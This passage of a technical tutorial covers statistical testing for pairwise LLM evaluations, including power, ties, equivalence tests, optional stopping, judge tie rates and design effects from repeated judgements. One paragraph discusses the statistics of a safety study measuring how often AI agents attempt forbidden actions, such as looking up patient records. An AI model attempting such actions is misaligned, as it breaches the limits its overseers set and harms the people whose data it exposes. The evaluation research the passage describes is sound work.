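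A fixed significance threshold is useful in some evaluations, such as when a team must either ship a new model or keep the old one. Setting the threshold in advance limits how often the team will ship a useless change. An exact p-value without one leaves more room to decide afterwards what counts as convincing. But 0.05 has no special status. A change that is easy to reverse may justify a looser level, and an expensive migration may justify a stricter one.

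For readers who don't face that decision, the exact p-value and an interval are more informative. Greenland and colleagues advise against replacing a known p-value with an inequality such as "p < 0.05", unless the value is very small (under 0.001, for example). Intervals help only if people don't use them as another yes-or-no test. Lytsy and colleagues describe a study of 330 published researchers in which some participants saw two similar results as confidence intervals. Of those who interpreted the intervals without bringing in significance, 95% recognised that the results were similar, compared with 40% of those who did bring it in.

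An evaluator can satisfy both kinds of reader by reporting the numbers of wins and losses, the exact p-value, the Wilson interval and any significance threshold set beforehand. The counts matter most, because a reader can calculate the p-value and the interval from them.

### One-sided and two-sided tests

A one-sided test counts only results in the candidate's favour, so its p-value is half the two-sided p-value when the candidate is ahead. For 113 wins in 200, the exact two-sided p-value is 0.077 and the one-sided p-value is 0.039.

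A one-sided test is legitimate if the question concerns only one direction. Greenland and colleagues give the example of asking whether a new drug is at least as good as the standard one. A one-sided test also suits a team that will replace its model only if the new one is better, because the team would keep its current model after either a tie or a heavy loss. A researcher who would report a surprising loss as a finding needs a two-sided test.

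In a one-sided test, the evaluator has to choose which system to test as the better one before seeing the data. Someone who waits to see which system is ahead, and then tests that side at the 0.05 level, is running a two-sided test at the 0.10 level. With 200 comparisons, they would declare a winner whenever either system reaches 113 wins. If the systems are equal, this happens 7.7% of the time, compared with 4.0% for the two-sided exact test at the 0.05 level, which requires 115 wins. A reader who sees a one-sided test with no explanation can double the p-value to be safe.

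### How many comparisons a test needs

Power is the probability that the test rejects 50% when the true win rate is some other stated value. Evaluators usually aim for 80%. The required sample size follows from two distances. For the z-test to reject at the 0.05 level, two-sided, the observed win rate must be at least $1.96 \times 0.5/\sqrt{n}$ above 50%. The observed rate varies around the true rate $\theta$ with standard deviation $\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/n}$. It exceeds the threshold 80% of the time if $\theta$ is 0.84 of these standard deviations above the threshold. So

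$$\theta - 0.5 = \frac{1.96 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{0.84\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}}{\theta - 0.5}\right)^2$$

For a true win rate of 60%, the numerator is $0.980 + 0.412 = 1.392$. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives 194 comparisons. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84.

| True win rate | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
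|---|---|---|
| 51% | 19,620 | 26,265 |
| 52% | 4,904 | 6,563 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,047 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 |
| 65% | 85 | 113 |
| 70% | 47 | 62 |

For small differences, the formula gives about $2/(\theta - 0.5)^2$ comparisons, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. The exact test needs slightly more comparisons than the table shows. Its power at a true win rate of 60% is about 76% with 194 comparisons and 82% with 210.

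Solving the formula for the win rate shows what an existing benchmark can detect. Arena-Hard-Auto, with 500 prompts, has 80% power to detect a true win rate of about 56%. MT-bench, with 80 questions, has the same power only for a true win rate of about 65%. Neither is large enough to reliably detect a true win rate of 52%.

Many sample-size calculators are for comparing two independent groups, so using one to test a win rate against 50% overestimates the sample needed. For 50% against 60%, they give about 388 observations per group, twice the total that a win rate needs. The closed-form calculation in the *evalci* library also uses a two-proportion formula, so it suits comparing two accuracies, not testing a win rate against 50%.

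Underestimating the required sample size is more harmful than overestimating it. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example in which two models answer the same questions, one with 65% accuracy and the other with 60%. The correct sample size is 1,028 questions, but three of the five formulas and tools the paper compares lead to 515 if the user adjusts their output for pairing in a way that looks natural. The paper doesn't establish how often researchers make this mistake.

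### Checking a published power claim

*SFT-TA* used win rates to study how many fine-tuning examples a model needs before its themes for interview data stop improving. GPT-4o compared outputs, shown in random order, from models trained on 100, 200, 300, 600 and 900 examples. Most of the improvement came between 100 and 300 examples. The study used one-sided tests, Wilson intervals and Holm's correction, which sets stricter significance levels when there are several tests. It claims that 100 pairs can detect a difference of roughly 20 points, meaning a true win rate of 70% instead of 50%.

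The formula above gives a smaller figure. With 100 comparisons, a two-sided test has 80% power for a true win rate of about 64%, a difference of 14 points. The study's 95% power target explains only part of the gap, because an exact one-sided test at the 0.05 level already has 95% power at about 66% and 99% power at 70%.

The 20 points look more reasonable with Holm's correction. If the correction covers the five training-set sizes, the strictest level is 0.01, and a one-sided test at that level requires at least 63 wins in 100. A candidate with a true win rate of 70% achieves this about 95% of the time. However, the study gives its calculation for the 0.05 level, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

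The study's rule that a gain is reliable only if the observed win rate is above 70% is harder to defend. The power calculation concerns the true win rate, and the observed rate can be higher or lower. A candidate with a true win rate of 70% would pass this rule only 46% of the time. To pass 80% of the time, it would need a true win rate of about 74%. The rule produces very few false positives, but it misses many improvements that the sample was large enough to detect.

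### Why significant results from small samples exaggerate

With 100 comparisons, a candidate needs at least 61 wins for its win rate to be significantly above 50% in the exact two-sided test. If its true win rate is 55%, every significant result in its favour therefore overstates its advantage by at least 6 points. The average win rate among such results is about 63%, so the apparent advantage is 13 points when the real one is 5.

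The exaggeration of the win rate in significant results shrinks as power increases. For a true win rate of 60%, the average significant result in the candidate's favour is 78% with 20 comparisons, 64% with 100 and 60% with 500. The observed win rate is unbiased over all evaluations, but it becomes biased when readers see only the significant ones because researchers leave out the rest.

A follow-up study planned from such a result can be too small. A researcher who sees a 78% win rate in a pilot with 20 prompts might conclude from the sample size formula that a few dozen more prompts are enough. If the true rate is 60%, a follow-up of that size will probably not find a significant difference from 50%. It is safer to choose a sample size based on the smallest difference that would matter.

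### Non-significant results and equivalence

A non-significant result can mean that the systems are nearly equal or that the sample was too small to detect a difference. Suppose two evaluators each run 100 comparisons of the same two systems and each find 58 wins, for a p-value of 0.13. It would be careless to report that two evaluations found no difference, because the combined result is 116 wins in 200, with a p-value of 0.028.

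Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant result. Showing confidence intervals makes this mistake less common but doesn't eliminate it. Lytsy and colleagues review work in which 39% of Australian students read a non-significant test result as "no effect", compared with 13% when they saw confidence intervals.

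No test can show that a true win rate is exactly 50%. An equivalence test can show that it is close enough. The evaluator first chooses the range of win rates that would make no practical difference, say 45% to 55%. The usual method then runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that $\theta$ is at most 0.45 and one of the hypothesis that it is at least 0.55:

$$z_L = \frac{w - 0.45}{\sqrt{0.45 \times 0.55/n}} \qquad z_U = \frac{0.55 - w}{\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45/n}}$$

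If $z_L$ and $z_U$ are both at least 1.645, the evaluator rejects both hypotheses at the 0.05 level and concludes that the systems are practically equivalent. For 510 wins in 1,000 comparisons, $z_L$ is 3.81 and $z_U$ is 2.54, so the systems count as practically equivalent.

Equivalently, one can check whether the 90% Wilson interval lies entirely within the chosen range. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests uses a 5% level. Lakens explains that combining this test with the usual test for a difference from 50% gives four possible outcomes.

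| Wins | 90% Wilson interval | Significantly different from 50%? | Equivalent within 45% to 55%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 of 200 | 52.2% to 63.6% | Yes | No |
| 58 of 100 | 49.8% to 65.8% | No | No |
| 510 of 1,000 | 48.4% to 53.6% | No | Yes |
| 5,100 of 10,000 | 50.2% to 51.8% | Yes | Yes |

Only the result of 58 wins in 100 is inconclusive. The result of 5,100 wins in 10,000 shows a real difference, but it is too small to matter if 5 points is the right choice for the smallest difference that matters.

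Choosing that limit is the hard part. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, suggest asking what size of effect would change a decision, and recommend stating and justifying the limits prominently. For psychologists who have no such basis, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that their sample gives them enough power to detect. This seems a poor choice for win rates, because with 100 comparisons it would set the limits about 14 points from 50%, so a candidate that wins 60% of the time would count as equivalent.

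Showing that a win rate falls within narrow limits around 50% takes a large sample. If the true win rate is 50%, showing with 80% power that it lies between 45% and 55% takes about 852 comparisons, slightly more than the 783 needed to detect a true rate of 55%. Narrowing the limits to 48% and 52% raises the number to about 5,350.

### Leaderboard gaps that need more questions

Kotawala applied this kind of power calculation to two public leaderboards. Both rank models by accuracy on questions with known answers, so the results are not about judges' preferences. For each pair of models, the paper calculates the number of questions needed for 80% power if the true gap were the same as the observed one:

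$$N^* = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma_D}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Here $\delta$ is the gap in accuracy and $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two models' scores on a question. Kotawala calls a gap unresolved if the benchmark has fewer than $N^*$ questions.

Kotawala compared every pair of five small open models on four tasks from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, making 40 comparisons. Eleven gaps were unresolved, including all seven of 2 points or less. Every gap above 5 points was resolved. On MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions, 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbours in the top ten were unresolved. Adjusting for similarity among questions on the same subject raised the number to 6.

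Gemma-7B scored 0.46 points higher than Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag, a task with 10,042 questions. Gemma alone was right on 295 questions and Llama alone on 249. If these count as wins and losses, Gemma's win rate is 54.2% on the 544 decided questions. The exact p-value is 0.054, and detecting a win rate of that size with 80% power would require about twice as many questions.

A gap counts as resolved only if it is at least 2.8 standard errors from zero, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. This is stricter than the usual threshold for significance, so an unresolved gap can still be significant. For example, one of the four unresolved gaps on MMLU-Pro has an exact p-value of 0.008, which most researchers would call significant. The 11 in 40 rankings counted as unresolved therefore include at least one that chance could not easily explain.

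Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair the measure adds no information beyond the p-value. Greenland and colleagues make the same point about any power calculation that uses the observed effect. The formula is more useful for planning a benchmark, when the designers enter the smallest gap they want the benchmark to detect.

### Stopping when the p-value falls below 0.05

All of these calculations are valid only if the evaluator chose the number of comparisons in advance. If the evaluator instead runs 100 comparisons, checks the p-value, and runs 100 more if it isn't yet below 0.05, a false positive is more likely because it can occur at either check. When the systems are equal and the evaluator checks at equal intervals with a z-test, the overall false positive rate is about 8% with two checks, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty. With no limit on the number of comparisons,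 the p-value will eventually fall below 0.05 even if the systems are exactly equal.

The simplest remedy is to fix the sample size and test once. An evaluator who wants the option of stopping early can plan a few checks and divide the significance level among them. With five checks at the 0.01 level each, the overall false positive rate can't exceed 5%.

Leaderboards often have no planned end, because new models and new votes keep arriving. For this situation Kotawala uses a test that remains valid however often the evaluator looks. It works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the systems are equal. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore reject equality at the 0.05 level as soon as it does. If the bets give equal weight to every possible win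 rate, the money after $k$ wins in $n$ comparisons is

$$e_n = \frac{2^n}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}}$$

For 116 wins in 200, $e_n$ is about 1.1, although the exact p-value is 0.028. The candidate would need 124 wins in 200 (62%) for $e_n$ to reach 20, compared with 115 for the fixed-sample test. In Kotawala's simulations of paired accuracy data, a similar test kept false positives below 5% but needed on average about twice as many questions as the fixed-sample calculation.

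## Ties

The tests so far use only wins and losses, but many judges can also declare a tie. Suppose a candidate wins 90 of 200 comparisons, loses 60 and ties 50. Its win rate is 60% if the evaluator drops the ties, 57.5% if each tie counts as half a win, and 45% if ties count as losses.

Let $p_W$, $p_L$ and $p_T$ be the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie on a randomly chosen prompt. The counts $W$, $L$ and $T$ then follow a trinomial distribution, which extends the binomial to three outcomes. The natural definition of equal systems is $p_W = p_L$, which does not require either system to win half of all comparisons.

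| Treatment of ties | Win rate in the example | What it estimates | Value for equal systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 90/150 = 60% | $p_W/(p_W + p_L)$ | 50% |
| Count each as half a win | 115/200 = 57.5% | $p_W + p_T/2$ | 50% |
| Count them as losses | 90/200 = 45% | $p_W$ | $(1 - p_T)/2$ |
| Forbid them | Between 45% and 70% | Share of forced choices for the candidate | Depends on how the judge breaks ties |

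Counting ties as losses for the candidate makes the baseline look better, even though it won only 60 comparisons. If the evaluator swapped the systems' roles and kept the rule, the baseline's win rate would be 30%. Two equal systems that tie a quarter of the time each win 37.5%, so comparing 45% with 50% tests whether the candidate wins a majority of all comparisons, not whether the systems are equal. *The sign test for paired data*, a teaching text, justifies the rule by saying that equal scores can't be evidence for a change. That is reasonable for a team reluctant to switch models, but the rule is very harsh, because a candidate that won 45% of comparisons and tied the rest would still fall short of 50%.

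Forbidding ties changes the judge's task, so the 90 wins, 60 losses and 50 ties don't determine what the result would have been. A forced choice may reveal a slight preference, but it may also be close to random or depend on something irrelevant, such as which answer came first. If the judge tossed a fair coin for each of the 50 ties, the candidate would have a 56% chance of reaching the 115 wins it needs for significance in the exact test. *A Trinomial Test for Paired Data When There are Many Ties* (Bian, McAleer and Wong, 2010) cites proofs from the 1950s that assigning ties at random is always worse than leaving them unassigned.

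### The variance of a half-win

Language model evaluations commonly count a tie as half a win. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Chatbot Arena's ranking has done this. It is a mistake to put 57.5% and $n = 200$ into the ordinary z formula, which gives $z = 2.12$ and a p-value of 0.034.

That formula assumes that every score is 0 or 1. With half-wins, the scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, and their mean is 0.5 if the systems are equal. A win or a loss is 0.5 away from the mean, so its squared deviation is 0.25. A tie is exactly at the mean and has no deviation at all. The variance of a single score is therefore $0.25(1 - p_T)$ instead of 0.25. Replacing $1 - p_T$ with the observed share of decided comparisons, 150/200, gives

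$$z = \frac{0.575 - 0.5}{0.5\sqrt{0.75}/\sqrt{200}} = 2.45$$

In terms of the counts, this is

$$z = \frac{W - L}{\sqrt{W + L}} = \frac{90 - 60}{\sqrt{150}} = 2.45$$

The p-value is 0.014. Dropping the ties and testing the 60% win rate in the remaining 150 comparisons gives exactly the same z-statistic, so the treatment of ties changes the estimated win rate but not the strength of evidence that the systems differ.

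The ordinary formula divides by $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $\sqrt{W + L}$, which makes the z-statistic too small by a factor of $\sqrt{1 - p_T}$. The test is therefore conservative and has less power. With 25% ties, a test at the 5% level has a false positive rate of about 2.4%, and with 50% ties the rate is about 0.6%.

According to Bian and colleagues, the version that counts each tie as half a win and keeps the full sample size goes back to Dixon and Mood in 1946, who noticed that it was a little too strict. They trace the corrected version to Putter in 1955. Krauth (1973), in *An Asymptotic UMP Sign Test in the Presence of Ties*, proved that a one-sided form of Putter's test is the most powerful available in large samples.

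For a confidence interval, the standard error should come from the observed scores:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\frac{W + L}{n} - \left(\frac{W - L}{n}\right)^2}$$

In the example, the standard error is 3.0 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 51.6% to 63.4%. Han and Kim handled ties correctly in their study of swapped judges by scoring each tie as 0.5 and using the standard error of the mean score.

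Counting ties as half-wins needs no more data than dropping them, because it reduces the variance as well as the margin. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) compares the two treatments on Chatbot Arena votes. For a model pair at the 10th percentile, the win rate was 13.3 points from 50% with ties dropped and 10.5 points with half-wins. Lee calculates that half-wins raise the number of judgements needed for 90% power from 186 to 300, but that increase would be correct only if the variance stayed the same. If both margins describe the same pair, 21% of its comparisons are ties, and either treatment needs about 236 comparisons in total, of which 186 are decided.

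### Why dropping ties is valid

The sign test is the exact binomial test applied to the decided comparisons. For 90 wins in 150 decided comparisons, it gives a two-sided p-value of 0.018. The evaluator did not choose the number of decided comparisons, which might seem to break the rule that the evaluator must choose $n$ in advance.

*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* explains why this isn't a problem. Once the number of ties is known to be $t$, the number of wins among the remaining comparisons follows an ordinary binomial distribution:

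$$W \mid T = t \;\sim\; \text{Binomial}\left(n - t,\; \frac{p_W}{p_W + p_L}\right)$$

If the systems are equal, the probability on the right is 0.5 whatever the tie rate. A 5% test therefore has a false positive rate of at most 5% when there are 50 ties, at most 5% when there are 51, and so on. The overall rate is an average of these rates, weighted by how likely each number of ties is:

$$P(\text{reject}) = \sum_t P(T = t)\,P(\text{reject} \mid T = t) \le 0.05$$

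The argument fails if the evaluator decides which comparisons are ties after seeing which system is ahead.

The paper uses this test to compare reasoning models on 30 competition mathematics questions. It uses a randomised version, which rejects the null hypothesis with a certain probability when the result is borderline, so that the false positive rate is exactly 5%. To check this rate, the researchers shuffle the two models' answers, which makes the null hypothesis true.

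Ties reduce the number of useful comparisons. Detecting a 60% win rate with 80% power takes 194 decided comparisons, so if 25% of comparisons are expected to be ties, the evaluator should plan for about 259 in total.

### The trinomial test

The sign test ignores ties, so four wins and no losses give a one-sided p-value of 0.0625 whether there were also six ties or none. Bian and colleagues consider this a waste of information and propose a trinomial test, which calculates how often equal systems would produce a lead of at least $W - L$, given a tie rate estimated from the data. With the six ties, the estimated tie rate is 60%. Equal systems would then give the candidate a lead of four or more 3.8% of the time, so the trinomial test rejects equality at the 5% level. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) applied this test to a user study in which participants could prefer either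 of two kinds of model or neither.

In simulations with ten comparisons, a 50% tie rate and a 45% chance of a win, the trinomial test had 53% power and the sign test had 35%. Much of this gain comes from the trinomial test's higher false positive rate. When the systems were equal and half the comparisons were ties, that rate was 3.3% for the trinomial test and 1.3% for the sign test, both below the nominal 5%. Unlike the sign test, the trinomial test doesn't guarantee a false positive rate of at most 5%, because it relies on an estimated tie rate.

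In large samples, the trinomial test seems to have no more power than the sign test, although Bian and colleagues argue that its advantage holds there too. When the tie rate is estimated from the data, the estimated variance of $W - L$ is $W + L$, so the large-sample trinomial test uses the same statistic as the sign test and rejects in the same cases. The trinomial test may be worth considering for a dozen comparisons with many ties, but not for several hundred.

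### When almost every comparison is a tie

A 60% win rate among decided comparisons doesn't show how strong the evidence is or how large the candidate's overall lead is. If 95% of 200 comparisons are ties, the candidate has six wins and four losses, which is almost no evidence. If 95% of 10,000 comparisons are ties, it has 300 wins and 200 losses. The p-value is then about 0.00001, so the lead is almost certainly not luck. But the candidate's half-win rate is only 50.5%, because the judge found no difference on 95% of the prompts.

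In the study of affiliation bias in model-written reviews, the 90.5% win rate seems to be based on only the 21 papers that weren't ties. If the model rated the other 231 papers equally under both groups of affiliations, the win rate was 53.4%, counting each tie as half a win. The bias has a clear direction but rarely changed the rating.

Evaluators should therefore report all three counts, such as "90 wins, 50 ties, 60 losses", so readers can calculate whichever win rate they prefer. If they have room for only one percentage, the half-win rate is less likely to exaggerate a difference when ties are common.

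Two systems may tie often because the prompts are easy, even if one system is more capable. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, examined three sets of human votes in which roughly 30% to 40% of comparisons were ties. They had GPT-4.1 score 3,000 queries for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest queries and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while the gap between the two models' ratings had little effect on the tie rate. Four rating systems also predicted results slightly better when they ignored ties than when they moved the two models' ratings closer together after each tie.

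In Lee's data, by contrast, ties were more common between closely matched models. Among heavily sampled pairs on Chatbot Arena, the median tie rate was 11.4%, but it was 21.1% for pairs with a decided win rate within 10 points of 50%. The results may disagree because many of Lee's pairs were badly mismatched. In half of the pairs, the better model won more than 82% of the decided votes, and ties are less likely when the gap is that large.

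### Tie rates differ between judges

The tie rate also depends on the judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had five models judge the same 400 pairs of MT-bench answers using several methods. The table shows the share of ties under three of these methods.

| Judge | Basic prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Both answer orders, with disagreement counted as a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 3% | 14% |
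| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% | 5% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 11% | 21% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 4% | 4% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24% | 4% | 33% |

Soumik gives the range of tie rates as 3% to 31%, although the highest figure is 33%. The judging method affects the number of ties about as much as the model does. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut Claude's ties from 98 to 14 but tripled GPT-4o's from 14 to 42. The human labels for these pairs included 97 ties, one fewer than Claude gave with the basic prompt. However, Claude's verdicts matched the human labels on only 58% of pairs, the lowest rate of the five, so it often declared ties on the wrong pairs.

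Tie rates also vary among newer judges. In Han and Kim's study, they ranged from 11.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 22.1% for GPT-6 Luna, on comparisons where the human voter had always picked a winner. For every judge, more than 90% of these ties came from comparisons where the two answer orders produced different verdicts, and very few came from the judge returning a tie in both orders. *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, uses a different protocol and records a tie when the judge's output is still unreadable after a second attempt.

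The format of the question can have an even larger effect. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers separately from 0 to 100, and 66.5% of pairs received identical scores. When the researchers showed it both answers and allowed it to say "tie", it almost always picked a winner. Many of the original ties were therefore due to coarse scoring and were not evidence of equal quality.

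Two judges can even have the same opinion of the systems and report different win rates because one is quicker to call a tie. Ameli and colleagues describe two standard models of ties that make this precise. In the Rao-Kupper model, a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold. For systems with strengths $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$,

$$p_W = \frac{\pi_1}{\pi_1 + \nu\pi_2} \qquad p_L = \frac{\pi_2}{\nu\pi_1 + \pi_2}$$

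where $\nu$ is 1 for a judge that never ties and grows with the threshold. If the candidate's strength is 1.5 times the baseline's, a judge with $\nu = 1$ gives it a 60% win rate. A judge with $\nu = 2$ gives 43% wins, 25% losses and 32% ties. Its win rate is 63% with ties dropped and 59% with half-wins.

The Davidson model instead has

$$p_W = \frac{\pi_1}{\pi_1 + \pi_2 + \nu\sqrt{\pi_1\pi_2}}$$

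and the same denominator for $p_L$. Here the ratio of wins to losses stays at 1.5 however often the judge ties, so dropping ties always gives 60%, while the half-win rate moves towards 50% as ties become more common. Neither model makes half-win rates comparable between judges, and only Davidson's makes decided win rates comparable. Ameli and colleagues found that both models, with a single tie parameter for all pairs, fitted Chatbot Arena's ties poorly, with errors above 10%. An evaluator who wants to compare two judges should therefore give them the same pairs and compare their individual verdicts, including the ties.

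## Repeated judgements, related prompts and the effective sample size

A model judge sometimes gives a different verdict when given the same two answers again, so some evaluators repeat each comparison several times. Suppose a judge compares a candidate with a baseline on 200 prompts, five times each, and the candidate wins 540 of the 1,000 judgements. Putting 54% and $n = 1{,}000$ into the z formula gives 2.53 and a p-value of 0.011. But the formula assumes 1,000 independent comparisons, and there are only 200 pairs of answers. A judge that picks the candidate's answer on the first call will probably pick it on the next four too.

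If a judge never changed its verdict on a prompt and preferred the candidate on 108 of 200 prompts, the z-statistic would be 1.13. Asking this judge 100 times per prompt would raise the naive z-statistic to 11.3 without adding any information. The unit of analysis, or what counts as one independent observation, is therefore the prompt, not the judgement.

### The design effect

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two judgements of the same prompt, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single judgement. The variance of the sum of $m$ judgements has $m$ terms of $\sigma^2$ and $m(m-1)$ covariance terms of $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of their average:

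$$\text{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. It is the ratio of the true variance to the variance that $m$ independent judgements would have. With $n$ prompts, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.8, the design effect for five judgements is $1 + 4 \times 0.8 = 4.2$. The 1,000 judgements are then worth about 238 independent ones, and the z-statistic falls to $2.53/\sqrt{4.2} = 1.23$, with a p-value of 0.22. The table gives these values for other correlations, and how often the naive test would reject at the 5% level if the systems were equal.

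| Correlation $\rho$ | Effective sample | z-statistic | p-value | False positive rate of the naive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2.53 | 0.01 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 556 | 1.89 | 0.06 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 333 | 1.46 | 0.14 | 26% |
| 0.8 | 238 | 1.23 | 0.22 | 34% |
| 1 | 200 | 1.13 | 0.26 | 38% |

Making more calls per prompt adds little when the correlation is high. Here, one call per prompt gives an effective sample size of 200, and five calls give 238. As $m$ grows, the effective sample size approaches its upper limit of $n/\rho$, which is 250.

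A correlation of 0.8 is plausible for a single judge. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models label 250 answers as right or wrong, ten times each under three prompts. On the subset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The models labelled individual answers rather than choosing between two, so the figures for pairwise judging may differ.

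Repeated calls are more useful for settling the verdict on an individual prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used 50 trials per question and found that the gain in reliability from a majority vote levelled off after about 20. That is a reason to repeat calls when each verdict matters in itself, such as when an evaluator is filtering training data, but 20 calls on the same prompt still don't count as 20 observations in a test of the win rate.

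### Votes from several judges

Different judges also tend to agree, so the design effect applies to panels of judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) built a panel of ten judges from five open-weight models with two prompt styles each. The judges compared answers from RewardBench, a dataset of answer pairs in which the better answer is labelled. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206, which gives a design effect of 2.85, so the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

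The researchers then drew 5,000 samples of 100 pairs from one category of the dataset and tested each in two ways. Treating all 1,000 votes as independent gave a significant result in 79% of samples, while treating each pair as one observation did so in 52%. In one sample, the same votes gave a z-statistic of 2.03 by the first method and 1.52 by the second. In the mathematics category, the two methods disagreed at most 2% of the time. The extra significant results show how much pooling the votes overstates the evidence, although they are not false positives, because the labelled answers were better.

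More accurate judges can still make correlated errors. Three leading models from different companies each judged 91% to 93% of pairs correctly, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found similar redundancy in nine judges from seven model families.

### Testing the prompt averages

The remedy doesn't require an estimate of $\rho$:

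1. Score each judgement 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.
2. Average the scores for each prompt.
3. Subtract 0.5 from each average, so that positive numbers favour the candidate.
4. Test whether these differences, one per prompt, centre on zero.

For the 200 prompts, suppose the judgements fall out like this:

| Wins out of five | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 88 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 72 |

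The candidate has 540 wins, as before, and the correlation between judgements of the same prompt is about 0.8. The prompt averages have a mean of 0.54 and a standard deviation $s$ of 0.459. A t-test divides the mean difference by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar{y} - 0.5}{s/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.04}{0.459/\sqrt{200}} = 1.23$$

The p-value is 0.22. The t-test assumes that the prompts are independent and that there are enough of them for the mean score to be roughly normal. The second assumption is safe with 200 prompts and scores between 0 and 1.

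The random sign-flip test keeps the size of each difference but gives it a random sign. The evaluator does this for all 200 prompts, takes the mean, and repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these means that are at least as far from zero as the observed mean, again about 0.22. The test assumes that under the null hypothesis each prompt is equally likely to favour the candidate or the baseline by any given amount. This is true if the two systems are interchangeable. In large samples the test is also approximately valid for systems that differ but have a true win rate of 50%.

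The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by absolute size and compares the total rank of the positive ones with that of the negative ones. Here it gives a p-value of 0.21. It assumes that the differences are symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis, and a large sample doesn't make that assumption less important.

Suppose the candidate wins four of five judgements on 125 prompts and loses all five on the other 75. It has won exactly 500 of 1,000 judgements, so the t-test and the sign-flip test find no difference. The Wilcoxon test favours the baseline, with a p-value of 0.006, because the baseline's wins are more lopsided and so have higher ranks. A majority vote on each prompt favours the candidate by 125 to 75, with a p-value of about 0.0005. Of these four tests, only the t-test and the sign-flip test concern the win rate, and the sign-flip test is the better of the two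 for a few dozen prompts or fewer.

### Three runs per configuration in a published evaluation

Pooling repeated runs doesn't always change the conclusion. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested whether six AI agents attempt forbidden actions, such as looking up patient records, under three system prompts. It compared the prompts in pairs for each agent, using 18 z-tests in total. Each rate pooled three runs of each of 84 configurations, for about 252 observations. The tests compared two rates of safe behaviour, not a win rate with 50%, but they raise the same issue.

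The researchers acknowledged that runs of the same configuration are correlated, which makes the standard errors too small. After correcting for 18 tests, they found 16 significant comparisons. They then kept one randomly chosen run per configuration, and 13 of the 16 remained significant across 100 random selections. The other three had the smallest effects of the 16.

This check is reassuring about the 13 but is weak evidence about the other three, because keeping one run discards two-thirds of the data and reduces the power to detect real effects. Averaging the three runs would have dealt with the correlation without discarding anything. The 84 configurations are 42 scenarios in two wordings each, so some dependence remains even with one run. But the agents faced the same scenarios under every system prompt, and the z-tests didn't account for this pairing, which probably made them less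 sensitive. A test on the average difference for each scenario would fix both problems.

### Prompts that share a source

Prompts can be related even if the judge sees each one once. An evaluator might write ten questions about each of 20 documents, and a candidate that handles one document badly may lose on most of its questions. If the candidate wins 116 of those 200 comparisons, the ordinary z-statistic is 2.26. A correlation of only 0.1 between outcomes on the same document gives a design effect of 1.9, which lowers the z-statistic to 1.64 and raises the p-value to 0.10.

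Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for such data. Let $s_{i,c}$ be the score on question $i$ in cluster $c$, where a cluster is a group of related questions, and let $\bar{s}$ be the overall mean. Then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} (s_{i,c} - \bar{s})(s_{j,c} - \bar{s})}$$

where SE is the ordinary standard error and $n$ is the total number of questions. Each product in the sum involves two different questions from the same cluster. If the candidate does better than average on both, or worse on both, the product is positive and the standard error grows. If scores within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. An equivalent calculation adds up the deviations in each cluster, squares the totals, sums them, takes the square root and divides by $n$.

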